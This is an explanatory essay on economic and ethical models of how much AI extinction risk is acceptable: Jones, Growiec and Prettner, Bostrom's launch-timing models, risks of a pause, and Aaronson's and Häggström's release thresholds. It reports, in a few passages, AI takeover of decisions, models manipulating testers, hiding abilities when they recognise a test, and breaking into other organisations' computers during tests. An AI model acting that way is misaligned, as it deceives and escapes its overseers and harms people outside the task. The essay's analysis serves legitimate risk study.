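| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c. It has to rise from 6 to 10, so log c must rise by 4. At 10% annual growth, that takes 40 years and multiplies consumption by about 55, an increase Jones compares with the gap between the United States and the least developed countries today. Yet the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a rise in expected utility of only about 12%, from 6 to 0.67 × 10, or 6.7.

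The answer also depends heavily on the annual risk. With logarithmic utility and an annual risk of 1.5%, the planner would run the AI for less than seven years and accept a total risk of about 10%. At 0.5%, the planner would run it for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%. Lowering the annual risk can therefore raise the total risk of extinction, because the planner runs the AI for much longer.

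### Why infinite wealth is a modest prize

When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption. If the only alternative were to stay at today's level forever, the break-even risk for infinite consumption would be 1 − 6/7, or 14%.

People would normally get richer without AI too, so Jones built a second model in which consumption grows by 2% a year if the planner refuses. The planner decides once whether to adopt the AI permanently, and the whole risk of extinction comes at that moment. Let r be the planner's discount rate plus the death rate minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 2% in total. When γ is 2, welfare per person now alive is

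7 / r − 1 / (r + g)

This is 325 with growth of 2%, about 342 with growth of 10%, and 350 if consumption becomes infinite at once. The break-even risk is therefore 4.9% for 10% growth and 7.1% for infinite consumption. When γ is 3, the two figures are 1.9% and 2.6%. When γ is 1.01, which makes utility almost logarithmic, they are 35% and 93%. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and notes that economists often assume a higher γ.

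One criticism of the model is that future people matter only through the discount rate. In the first model they don't affect the choice at all, because a lasting gain in consumption and a lasting loss of life both scale with the number of future people. In the second model, r gives distant generations almost no weight. They would be rich even without AI, so counting them more heavily makes the planner more cautious. Lowering r to 0.55% reduces the break-even risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, and this risk approaches zero as r does.

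### Growiec and Prettner's lower limits

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, start from a chain of events. AI may become able to do every economically valuable task better than people (with probability p₁) and then take over the most important decisions (p₂). Its goals may conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃). If they don't, they may still drift later in a way that nobody can correct (p₄). The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

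p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is 50%, the total is about 19%. An AI might, for example, pursue a goal that leaves out something people need, such as breathable air, or stop working after people have come to depend on it. Growiec and Prettner also argue that explosive growth is impossible without an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. People therefore could not get the full benefit without the danger.

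The table shows what the model's planner would accept if AI raised growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the discount rate were 3%. The second column assumes that extinction would be immediate if it happened. The third assumes that extinction is certain but comes later.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | 20 years |
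| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | about 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner think a coefficient of 1.5 is realistic. If the annual danger also kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with that coefficient would almost never adopt the AI.

Their limit of 0.001% when γ is 2 is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%, though they assume much faster growth. Most of the difference comes from their assumption about how well off people already are. Their figures imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value, as if that level were a dollar a year. When γ is 1.5, utility today is then 99.5% of the maximum, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, the same growth and discount rate would give a limit of about 16%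 instead of 0.28%. The very low limits are therefore weak evidence against taking the risk, since people's choices about safety don't suggest that they value life so highly.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their results support this only if utility has no ceiling. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the highest acceptable risk from 45% to 88% when γ is 1 and utility has no ceiling, but lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08% when γ is 1.5 and utility has a ceiling.

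### Growth and danger without AI

Jones's first model has no growth once the AI is off, which makes running the AI more attractive. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post named after Jones's paper, Tom Houlden (2024) added growth of 2% a year outside the period of AI use and spread the danger over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the best period of use fell from 37 years to 15. The change was smaller in most other cases, partly because the periods were already short.

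Both of Jones's models also assume that refusing AI carries no risk of extinction. Houlden, like Growiec and Prettner, points out that a constant background risk works like a higher discount rate. It therefore matters mainly if AI would remove it. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, a background risk of 0.1% a year would raise Jones's break-even risk from 4.9% to 9.6% if a successful AI ended the background risk. Growiec and Prettner warn that AI might instead increase other dangers, for example by helping people design deadly pathogens.

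Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who criticised models in which stagnation is safe, find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster development makes people both richer and safer. But they also explain, in a passage reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth leaves the total risk unchanged if it only makes dangerous experiments happen sooner, and adds to the risk if doing more of them at once makes each one more dangerous. A jump from 2% to 10% growth could therefore be too fast even if stopping growth altogether would be worse.

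### Who gets the gains

Jones assumes that everyone's consumption rises at the same rate. In the forum discussion *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth*, a reader called it naive to expect AI to benefit everyone equally. If γ is 2 and AI gives infinite consumption to one person in a hundred while everyone else stays at today's average, average utility would rise from 6 to 6.01, and the break-even risk would be only 0.17%.

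Gains that went mainly to poor people would justify more risk. Jones notes that people with low consumption have more reason to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With logarithmic utility, someone who lives on a tenth of the American average values a year of life at 3.7 years of consumption. This person would want to run the AI even at the 2% annual risk that the average American would refuse.

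With γ at 2, the model cannot describe the world's poor. A life on a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year, has a utility of zero. In the least developed countries, where Jones puts living standards at about a fiftieth of the American level, utility would be −43. Those people's deaths would then count as an improvement in the model, so its calculations apply only to a population that is already fairly rich.

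### Lowering the risk

Jones says the annual risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". His second model calculates the break-even risk instead, but anyone who uses the result still has to estimate the actual risk. He later cited a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A planner with γ at 2 who expects only 10% growth would reject either risk, while one with logarithmic utility would accept either.

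People can also try to reduce the risk before they accept it. Houlden modelled a six-month pause before the use of an AI that would bring 30% growth and an annual risk of 1%. A pause that lowered this risk to 0.9% raised the value of the future by up to 3.3%, but only when extra consumption lost its value slowly. A planner in that position would run the AI for decades, and so benefit from the lower risk for longer. In other cases the pause reduced the value of the future by around 0.4%. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but he reported in 2025 that an error in his code had affected those results.

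In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. If an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. In his main example, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of output every year, even without counting future generations. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best share averages more than 8%, though it is zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones had to guess both the risk and how well the spending would work.

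*The Economics of p(doom)* supports spending even more. With logarithmic utility, its planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But in *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that people who expect extinction care less about the future, so they have less incentive to pay to prevent it.

### Longer lives and larger populations

Jones accepts much higher risks if AI also helps people live longer. He assumes that it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

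| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the longer lives matter far more than the growth. With γ at 2, they would justify a risk of about 26% even if growth stayed at 2%. A ceiling on utility limits how good a year can be, but not how many years people can live. Jones says longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". Halving the death rate lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, which increases the discounted number of life-years by a third. The break-even risk for that gain alone is 25%.

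Giving the future more weight now raises the break-even risk, whereas before it lowered it. If r is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, the break-even risk for infinite consumption is 91%, even when γ is 3. This result depends on a larger population. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths raise the annual population growth rate by half a percentage point. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, and the population stayed the size it would have been without AI, r would not change. The break-even risk for 10% growth with γ at 2 would then be 4.9% again.

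Jones replies that permanent population growth isn't essential. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles once and then stays constant. A planner who doesn't discount would still accept a risk of up to 50% for this. But here too, the planner gains only because more people are alive at any one time.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), tests how much the value of extra people matters. In Jones's version, with infinite consumption and half the death rate, the acceptable risk of extinction was 30%. It rose to 52% when AI increased population growth from 1% to 2% a year. It was 36% with utility logarithmic in population size, and 8% with a still more cautious function. Without some such limit on the value of extra people, fast enough population growth would justify almost any risk. Readers in the forum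 discussion also objected that Jones leaves out digital people and space settlement, which could greatly increase both what AI might add and what extinction would destroy.

His planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because both give each person a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits. On an impersonal view, births can make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction, which is a good reason to doubt that the two can be measured in the same units.

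On a person-affecting view, the two are much closer, because people who are already alive gain from a longer life whatever happens to the birth rate. Doubling the value of their remaining lives would again justify a risk of up to 50%. If they discounted later years by 1% a year and would otherwise have a 1% annual death rate, doubling their life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 25%. Bostrom's comparison of building superintelligence with risky surgery also relies on longer lives for people who are already alive.

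## Bostrom's comparison of building superintelligence with risky surgery

In Jones's model, longer lives justified far more risk than economic growth did. In a working paper that was public by February 2026, Bostrom treats longer lives as the main benefit of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and works out when people should launch it.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Critics of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette instead,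 which Bostrom thinks is the wrong comparison because people who refuse superintelligence are not safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else is on course to die within decades.

The comparison depends on the paper's person-affecting view. A patient who refuses surgery will die of the disease, but humanity can outlast all its present members as long as people have children. Bostrom planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it for future work that he says "might never get done".

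### The 97% limit

Bostrom assumes that, without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. This is roughly the difference between global life expectancy, 73, and the median age, a little over 30. He also assumes that a successful launch would lead to new medicine that gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, a person can expect to live another 1 / 0.0007 years, or about 1,400. The break-even risk of killing everyone immediately is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now.

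The calculation assumes that everyone would get the longer life. If only one person in a hundred did, the average remaining life after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 97% to 25%. The calculation also assumes that nothing worse than death could happen. If a launch had a 10% chance of leading to 1,400 years of misery, as bad as the good life would be good, the limit would be 77%.

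### Choosing a launch date

The 97% limit applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research can reduce the danger, people may do better to wait, although some of them will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, the risk from a launch starts at p₀ and falls at a constant rate k. People die at a rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place after

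t* = (1/k) × ln( p₀ × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) )

years, or immediately if this is negative. Here m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ is 1/1,400.

For example, suppose the risk is 50% today and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk by five percentage points. A person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, but this matters only half as much because the launch would have failed half the time anyway, so waiting is worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk has fallen to about 19%, and another year would reduce it by only about two percentage points, which is no longer enough to make up for the deaths during the delay.

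The best wait is short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. With a starting risk of 80%, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, 14.3 years if it falls by 1% a year, and 4.6 years if it falls by 50% a year.

Bostrom then adds three refinements. The table shows how long he finds it best to wait before launching when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row adds to the assumptions of the row above. The second column follows from his formulas and gives the highest acceptable risk if the only options were to launch now or never.

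| Assumptions | Limit if now or never | Best wait, 20% starting risk | Best wait, 50% starting risk | Best wait, 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

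Discounting matters because most of the benefit lies far in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years that people already expect are worth about 18. A better life after launch gives people more reason to launch early. But even if that life were infinitely good, they should still wait when the starting risk is above about 34%, because a failed launch would lose them the chance to live it.

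For the last row, Bostrom uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, based on studies of how people value years of life. Someone with this coefficient would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death if surviving doubled their remaining years. Someone who would refuse that gamble has a higher coefficient and should wait longer than the table suggests.

Bostrom says that these refinements change the best launch date but not the general picture. This is true of the results in the table, but not when safety research is very slow. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the 3% discount rate changes the best plan from launching immediately to waiting 612 years, which for everyone now alive is the same as never launching.

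In every row of the table, people who start with a risk of 50% or more should launch when the risk has fallen to between 15% and 25%, which is close to the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette with a single bullet. Bostrom's objection to the comparison is therefore that it treats refusal as safe, and this does not show that launching would be less dangerous than Russian roulette.

### A pause just before deployment

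Safety research may speed up once a dangerous system exists, because researchers can then examine it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Bostrom therefore divides the time after the system exists into four stages, in which risk falls at 70% a year for a few weeks or months, then at 25% a year for about a year, then at 5% or 10% a year for several years, and finally at 2% a year.

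If the first stage lasts four months and the second a year, the risk would halve in those 16 months, while about 3% of people would die of ordinary causes. Halving it again at 5% a year would take more than 13 years, and about 29% of people would die in that time. In this model, a pause of a few months to a few years is therefore best for a wide range of starting risks.

If people can also control how soon the system arrives, it may be best to hurry towards it and then pause. In one of Bostrom's examples, the system would normally be ready in five years, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". However, in the model, hurrying reduces safety only by giving researchers less time before the system is ready. If a race also made developers careless, or unwilling to pause at the end, hurrying would be more dangerous than it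 is in the model. Bostrom observes that competition limits the time for a pause, because the leading developers are only a few months apart.

Tests can also help people decide when to launch. Bostrom models a system whose risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, with each equally likely. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk. If people tested it immediately, one pass would lower their average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, while one failure would raise it to about 80%. They should therefore decide in advance how they will respond to the results, instead of fixing a launch date. In most of his examples, this leads to a launch within a year or two unless the starting risk is high. The tests help only if decision-makers are willing to delay when a system fails.

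The best launch date also depends on how dangerous the wait would be. More people would die during the wait if weaker AI helped people make new biological weapons, and fewer would die if medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people knew the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch after 50 years, because most people now alive could still expect to benefit.

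Some readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a cure for ageing is without superintelligence, although it could change the answer so much. He replied that progress on ageing had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Others suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He agreed that this would justify a longer wait if it worked, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for it. A full estimate would have to include the chance of a cure without superintelligence, which his main tables leave out.

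### Who gains from an early launch

Individuals differ widely from the average. Under Bostrom's first formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date would be about four months away for someone with ten years left to live and nearly 13 years away for someone with 60 years left. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view makes the best launch date earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor generally gain from an early launch. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

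The effect depends on who counts as worse off. If the worse off are those who have lived the fewest years so far, the young have priority and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects this view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks their claims are probably equal, even though the 20-year-old has already lived twice as long.

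Some people think that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. If so, the launch of superintelligence should be considerably later, because the old would have little to gain from it and the young could lose the years they would normally expect. Bostrom replies that extra years may seem unattractive now because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, who were asked how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month.

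However, Bostrom judges who is worse off by how long they would live without a launch. If a failed launch killed a 10-year-old and an 80-year-old, the child would have had a far shorter life. A prioritarian who judges by how lives actually turn out would give the child's loss extra weight, so priority for the worse off doesn't always favour an early launch.

### The same model with future generations included

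In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom showed that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay to technology can be worthwhile if it reduces existential risk. If a good future would last a billion years and every year counts equally, reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of it. On a person-affecting view, a delay of even 200 years would be useless, because everyone now alive would die before it ended.

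A simplified illustration, which comes from neither paper, shows how much this difference matters. It has the same structure as a model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom lists among earlier work on the subject. Let r(t) be the transition risk if people launch after t years. It starts at 20% and halves every five years. Let h be the yearly danger while they wait. The aim is to choose t so as to maximise

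e^(−ht) × (1 − r(t))

The overall chance of success is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. At the best launch date, the chance that the launch succeeds is rising at the same percentage rate as the chance of surviving the wait is falling.

On an impersonal view, h is the background risk of extinction. If that risk is 0.1% a year, it is best to wait about 24 years. On a person-affecting view that counts only a person's chance of living to see a successful launch, h is the ordinary death rate, and if that rate is 2.5% a year, it is best to wait about two years.

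| | Launch after about 2 years | Launch after about 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the launch | 15% | 0.7% |
| Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | 85% | 97% |
| Chance that an average person alive today reaches a successful launch | 81% | 54% |

Both groups could agree on every number in this table and still choose different dates. But even a fairly small concern for later generations would bring the dates closer together. If people alive today gave up a tenth of their own chance of reaching a successful launch, they could wait about 11 years instead of two, which would raise humanity's chance of survival from 85% to about 95%.

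Governments and companies may also be more impatient than either group. A government that cared only about its own survival and saw a 1% risk of being destroyed each year would launch when the risk from launching had fallen to about 7%. On the impersonal view, people should wait until that risk is 0.7%. A discovery that reduced it from 10% to 5% could therefore make things worse by persuading this government to launch when it would otherwise have kept working on safety.

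### Future people and the wishes of the living

Many critics object that the paper leaves out future people. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped establish the case for protecting the long-term future. Other readers say that the choice of moral view decides the result before any calculation, because a high risk will seem worthwhile if only people now alive count and superintelligence is their only hope of a much longer life.

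Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it could be part of a more complicated view, or have some votes in a "moral parliament", where people who are unsure about ethics give each theory a share of the decision. He also pointed out that his earlier papers had worked out what follows from an impersonal view. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but we can't use his launch dates to decide what to do until someone combines them with the dates that other moral views support.

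Several people defended the person-affecting approach. They argued that it isn't selfish, because it can give equal weight to billions of strangers, and that it is far from obvious that creating happy people matters as much as helping those who already exist. If enormous numbers of possible future people count equally, the interests of everyone alive become almost irrelevant to the decision. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum post, traces the opposing view to *Astronomical Waste* and rejects the claim that the risk of extinction puts AI in a different category from subjects such as housing and medicine, one that requires a separate method of analysis.

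Another criticism is that, even if only existing people count, the paper leaves out much of what they want. They may want humanity to continue, their grandchildren to have children, or the world to remain one they can understand. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives. He thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because an old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person might accept an earlier one for the sake of a grandparent. Häggström objects that this still covers only relatives who are already alive. The calculation leaves out an existing person's wish for humanity to survive, even though extinction would defeat that wish.

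Defenders reply that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future. Birth rates are falling, and governments spend much more on present voters than on preventing climate change. Critics counter that rules require nuclear waste to remain safe for hundreds of years. None of this evidence measures how much of their own life expectancy people would give up to prevent extinction. But as the illustration above shows, people could prefer a later launch even if they valued future generations less than themselves.

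Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of death for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and people might choose differently if they were already seriously ill. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Bostrom could reply that people are mistaken about what is good for them, but Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a 95% risk of death on everyone for that reason.

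### Killing most people so that a few live longer

Like Jones, Bostrom treats a chance of killing everyone as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of the population. A critic used this to challenge the 97% limit. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people but gave the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average remaining life would rise from 40 to 42 years, so the launch would pass the simple test, but most people would consider it an atrocity. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think a 97% chance of extinction is worse, because the 3% who survived the launch could have descendants.

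Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It ignores how the benefits are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years, which is why he built the other models. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good or bad.

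The first reply deals with the 97% figure but not the general objection. In the later models, launching can still be the better choice at a risk of about 20%, and most people would also be horrified by a plan certain to kill one person in five for the benefit of the rest. The second reply may help defend a government that merely fails to stop a launch, but it does little to defend the company that carries one out, because that company would be causing the deaths itself.

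### From a model to policy advice

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also says that he is considering only one moral perspective, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause". Häggström fears that policymakers will treat the results as advice to go faster, while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring the consequences of an assumption. Bostrom told another reader that people might well quote the paper this way, as they do with much of his work, but that he was not good at keeping to a message.

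The paper makes this misreading easier than necessary by presenting the surgery comparison as correct in general and offering "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical conclusion. In the copy on his website, Bostrom calls it "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the copy posted to a forum he calls this only "plausible". The copy available in August 2026 was still labeled version 1.0.

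### How a pause could backfire

A planner in these models can choose a date, but real governments and companies would have to start a pause and maintain it. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause could go wrong.

A pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire if it is badly timed. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. If campaigners' demands for a pause are ignored and no disaster follows, people may stop believing their warnings. A campaign could also push some supporters towards violence, or prompt AI companies to unite against safety researchers and play down the danger.

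A pause also creates problems if it does not cover everyone. Development could move to less careful companies, less cooperative countries or secret programmes. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Even trying to negotiate a pause could convince governments that AI is strategically vital and intensify their rivalry. If they agreed to one, some might cheat, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict.

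Badly written rules could create paperwork and slow useful applications without reducing the main risk. A pause could also damage the economy and make people more willing to fight over what they have. During the pause, the world would remain exposed to dangers that more advanced AI might have helped prevent.

A pause could make later development more dangerous. If computer chips and algorithms kept improving while developers could not build larger systems, AI might advance suddenly once the pause ended. People would also have had less experience of living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, ordinary computers could become powerful enough to run a dangerous system, and no government could then control it.

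Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent, and enforcing it could lead towards totalitarian government. One cause of endless delay could be procrastination, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer repeatedly putting off getting into cold water. Even without procrastination, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. After those decades, new people with the same preference could have replaced them.

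These are serious possibilities, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is. Some also call for opposite remedies. Strict worldwide enforcement would make it harder to move development elsewhere but increase the danger of a permanent ban or an oppressive government. He acknowledges that even a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research. Anyone comparing a pause with continued development would also need to list the ways a race could go wrong.

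Bostrom thinks the risks depend on who imposes the pause. He sees a leading developer using its head start for extra safety work as a relatively attractive option, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy, military control and indefinite extension. A worldwide ban could prevent development from moving elsewhere, but only with strong enforcement. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, they might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle.

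## Releasing and slowing advanced AI: what risk is acceptable and who decides

Bostrom's planner chooses a single launch date for the whole world. In practice, several competing companies release new models every few months, and each company largely decides for itself whether its own are safe enough. To decide this on principle, a company would have to know how much risk of extinction is acceptable.

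### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He introduced the term in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI, and confessed that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

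If refusing is safe, a 2% limit on the risk of extinction implies that the answers would make the future about 2% better. On an impersonal view that is an enormous benefit, because 2% of a billion-year future is 20 million years. People might also find many of the answers later without AI.

Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. He gives a different reason for Aaronson's 2%, which is that AI might save us from the many other dangers we face. Aaronson develops this idea in a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*. Even before AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. He gave the race to build AI about a 2% chance of playing a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher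 chance of playing a central part in saving humanity. He therefore favoured going ahead, "with extreme caution".

The Faust parameter is the highest risk a person would accept, though some readers mistook it for an estimate of the danger. Someone who shared Aaronson's limit but put the risk from AI at 30%, as one of his commenters did, would want development to stop.

Other dangers justify a risk from AI only to the extent that AI would reduce them. Suppose they carry a 10% risk of extinction over the century. If a successful AI would halve that risk and bring no other benefit, the break-even extinction risk from AI is 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5%. Aaronson himself thought AI had not yet lowered the total risk and might have made the world more volatile.

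Aaronson also warned that people can do harm by opposing a technology. Campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s thought they were saving the world, but he argued that they made reactors so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel instead. However, later generations can still reverse that choice by building reactors, which would be impossible after an extinction. Aaronson has since moved towards the pessimists. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post named after a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and that the least he could do was update his views.

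### From one release to many

Häggström begins with a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it starts to open and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Writing in August 2025, before GPT-5 was released, Häggström compares this with OpenAI's decision to release it. A new model can do far more good than saving five minutes, but it may endanger eight billion people instead of four. Nobody knows the probability of disaster, and OpenAI, unlike the taxi driver, does not first ask the people it may endanger.

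Even a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He would take that figure seriously but would not forbid a release because of it alone, since he doubts expected value is reliable when a tiny probability is multiplied by a vast loss. He says only that his own Faust parameter is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. A reader of his newsletter asked for the calculation and was told that the problem is too complicated for an exact one.

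His main objection to the Faust parameter is that companies might apply it to each release separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance of surviving n such releases is 0.98^n, or about 82% after ten and 49% after 35. Huemer found the same difficulty with thresholds for killing, and companies now release models often enough for it to matter within a few years.

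The calculation assumes that each release is a separate gamble. Suppose instead that every company used the same training method, and the only danger was a 2% chance that this method fails as soon as anyone uses it on a powerful enough model. The total risk would then be 2%, however many models followed. The real risk is probably somewhere between these two cases. Surviving many releases of weak models is poor evidence that strong ones will be safe, and Häggström thinks that testing has seemed to work so far mostly because no model has been capable enough to seriously challenge it.

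A better limit would cover the whole course of development. To keep the total risk over 35 independent releases below 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. The companies would also have to share the limit, because if five companies each kept their own total to 2%, the combined risk would be almost 10%.

It is less clear how to treat risk that humanity has already survived. A planner who maximises expected value ignores it and compares only the remaining risks with the remaining benefits. This is reasonable if the planner considers every future release, but one who considers only the next release might, like Cowen's player, keep taking the gamble indefinitely.

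Applying the limit at release is also too late. Companies can test a model only by letting their own staff use it, and Häggström notes that a model skilled at manipulation could influence these testers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers, mostly during tests. A limit on public releases alone would not have covered those tests.

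Any limit on acceptable risk requires an estimate of the risk, and the companies' tests do not provide one. Under the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the company rated each model's abilities in cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting on its own. The highest of the four ratings determined what the company could do with the model. Such a rating measures how dangerous a model could be, but not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Häggström adds that testers cannot try every situation, and a model able to recognise a test might hide its abilities. He therefore thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

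### Consent

The taxi passengers can refuse, but most people have no say in whether a company releases a model. A doctor needs a patient's informed consent before taking a serious risk with the patient's life, but Häggström finds this requirement hard to apply to technologies that affect everyone. If everyone had to agree, anyone could veto a project, and most large projects would be impossible. He thinks such a rule would have stopped the technological progress that made people rich. If fewer people had to agree, some would face a risk they had refused. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that nobody should call such an arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

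If both building AI and stopping it required everyone's agreement, neither could happen. Some people object to building it, and a patient dying of a disease that AI might soon help to cure has not consented to a delay. Giving a veto only to the people who object to building it assumes that imposing a danger is worse than withholding a cure. The doctrine of doing and allowing supports that assumption, but less clearly when a government stops other people from developing the cure.

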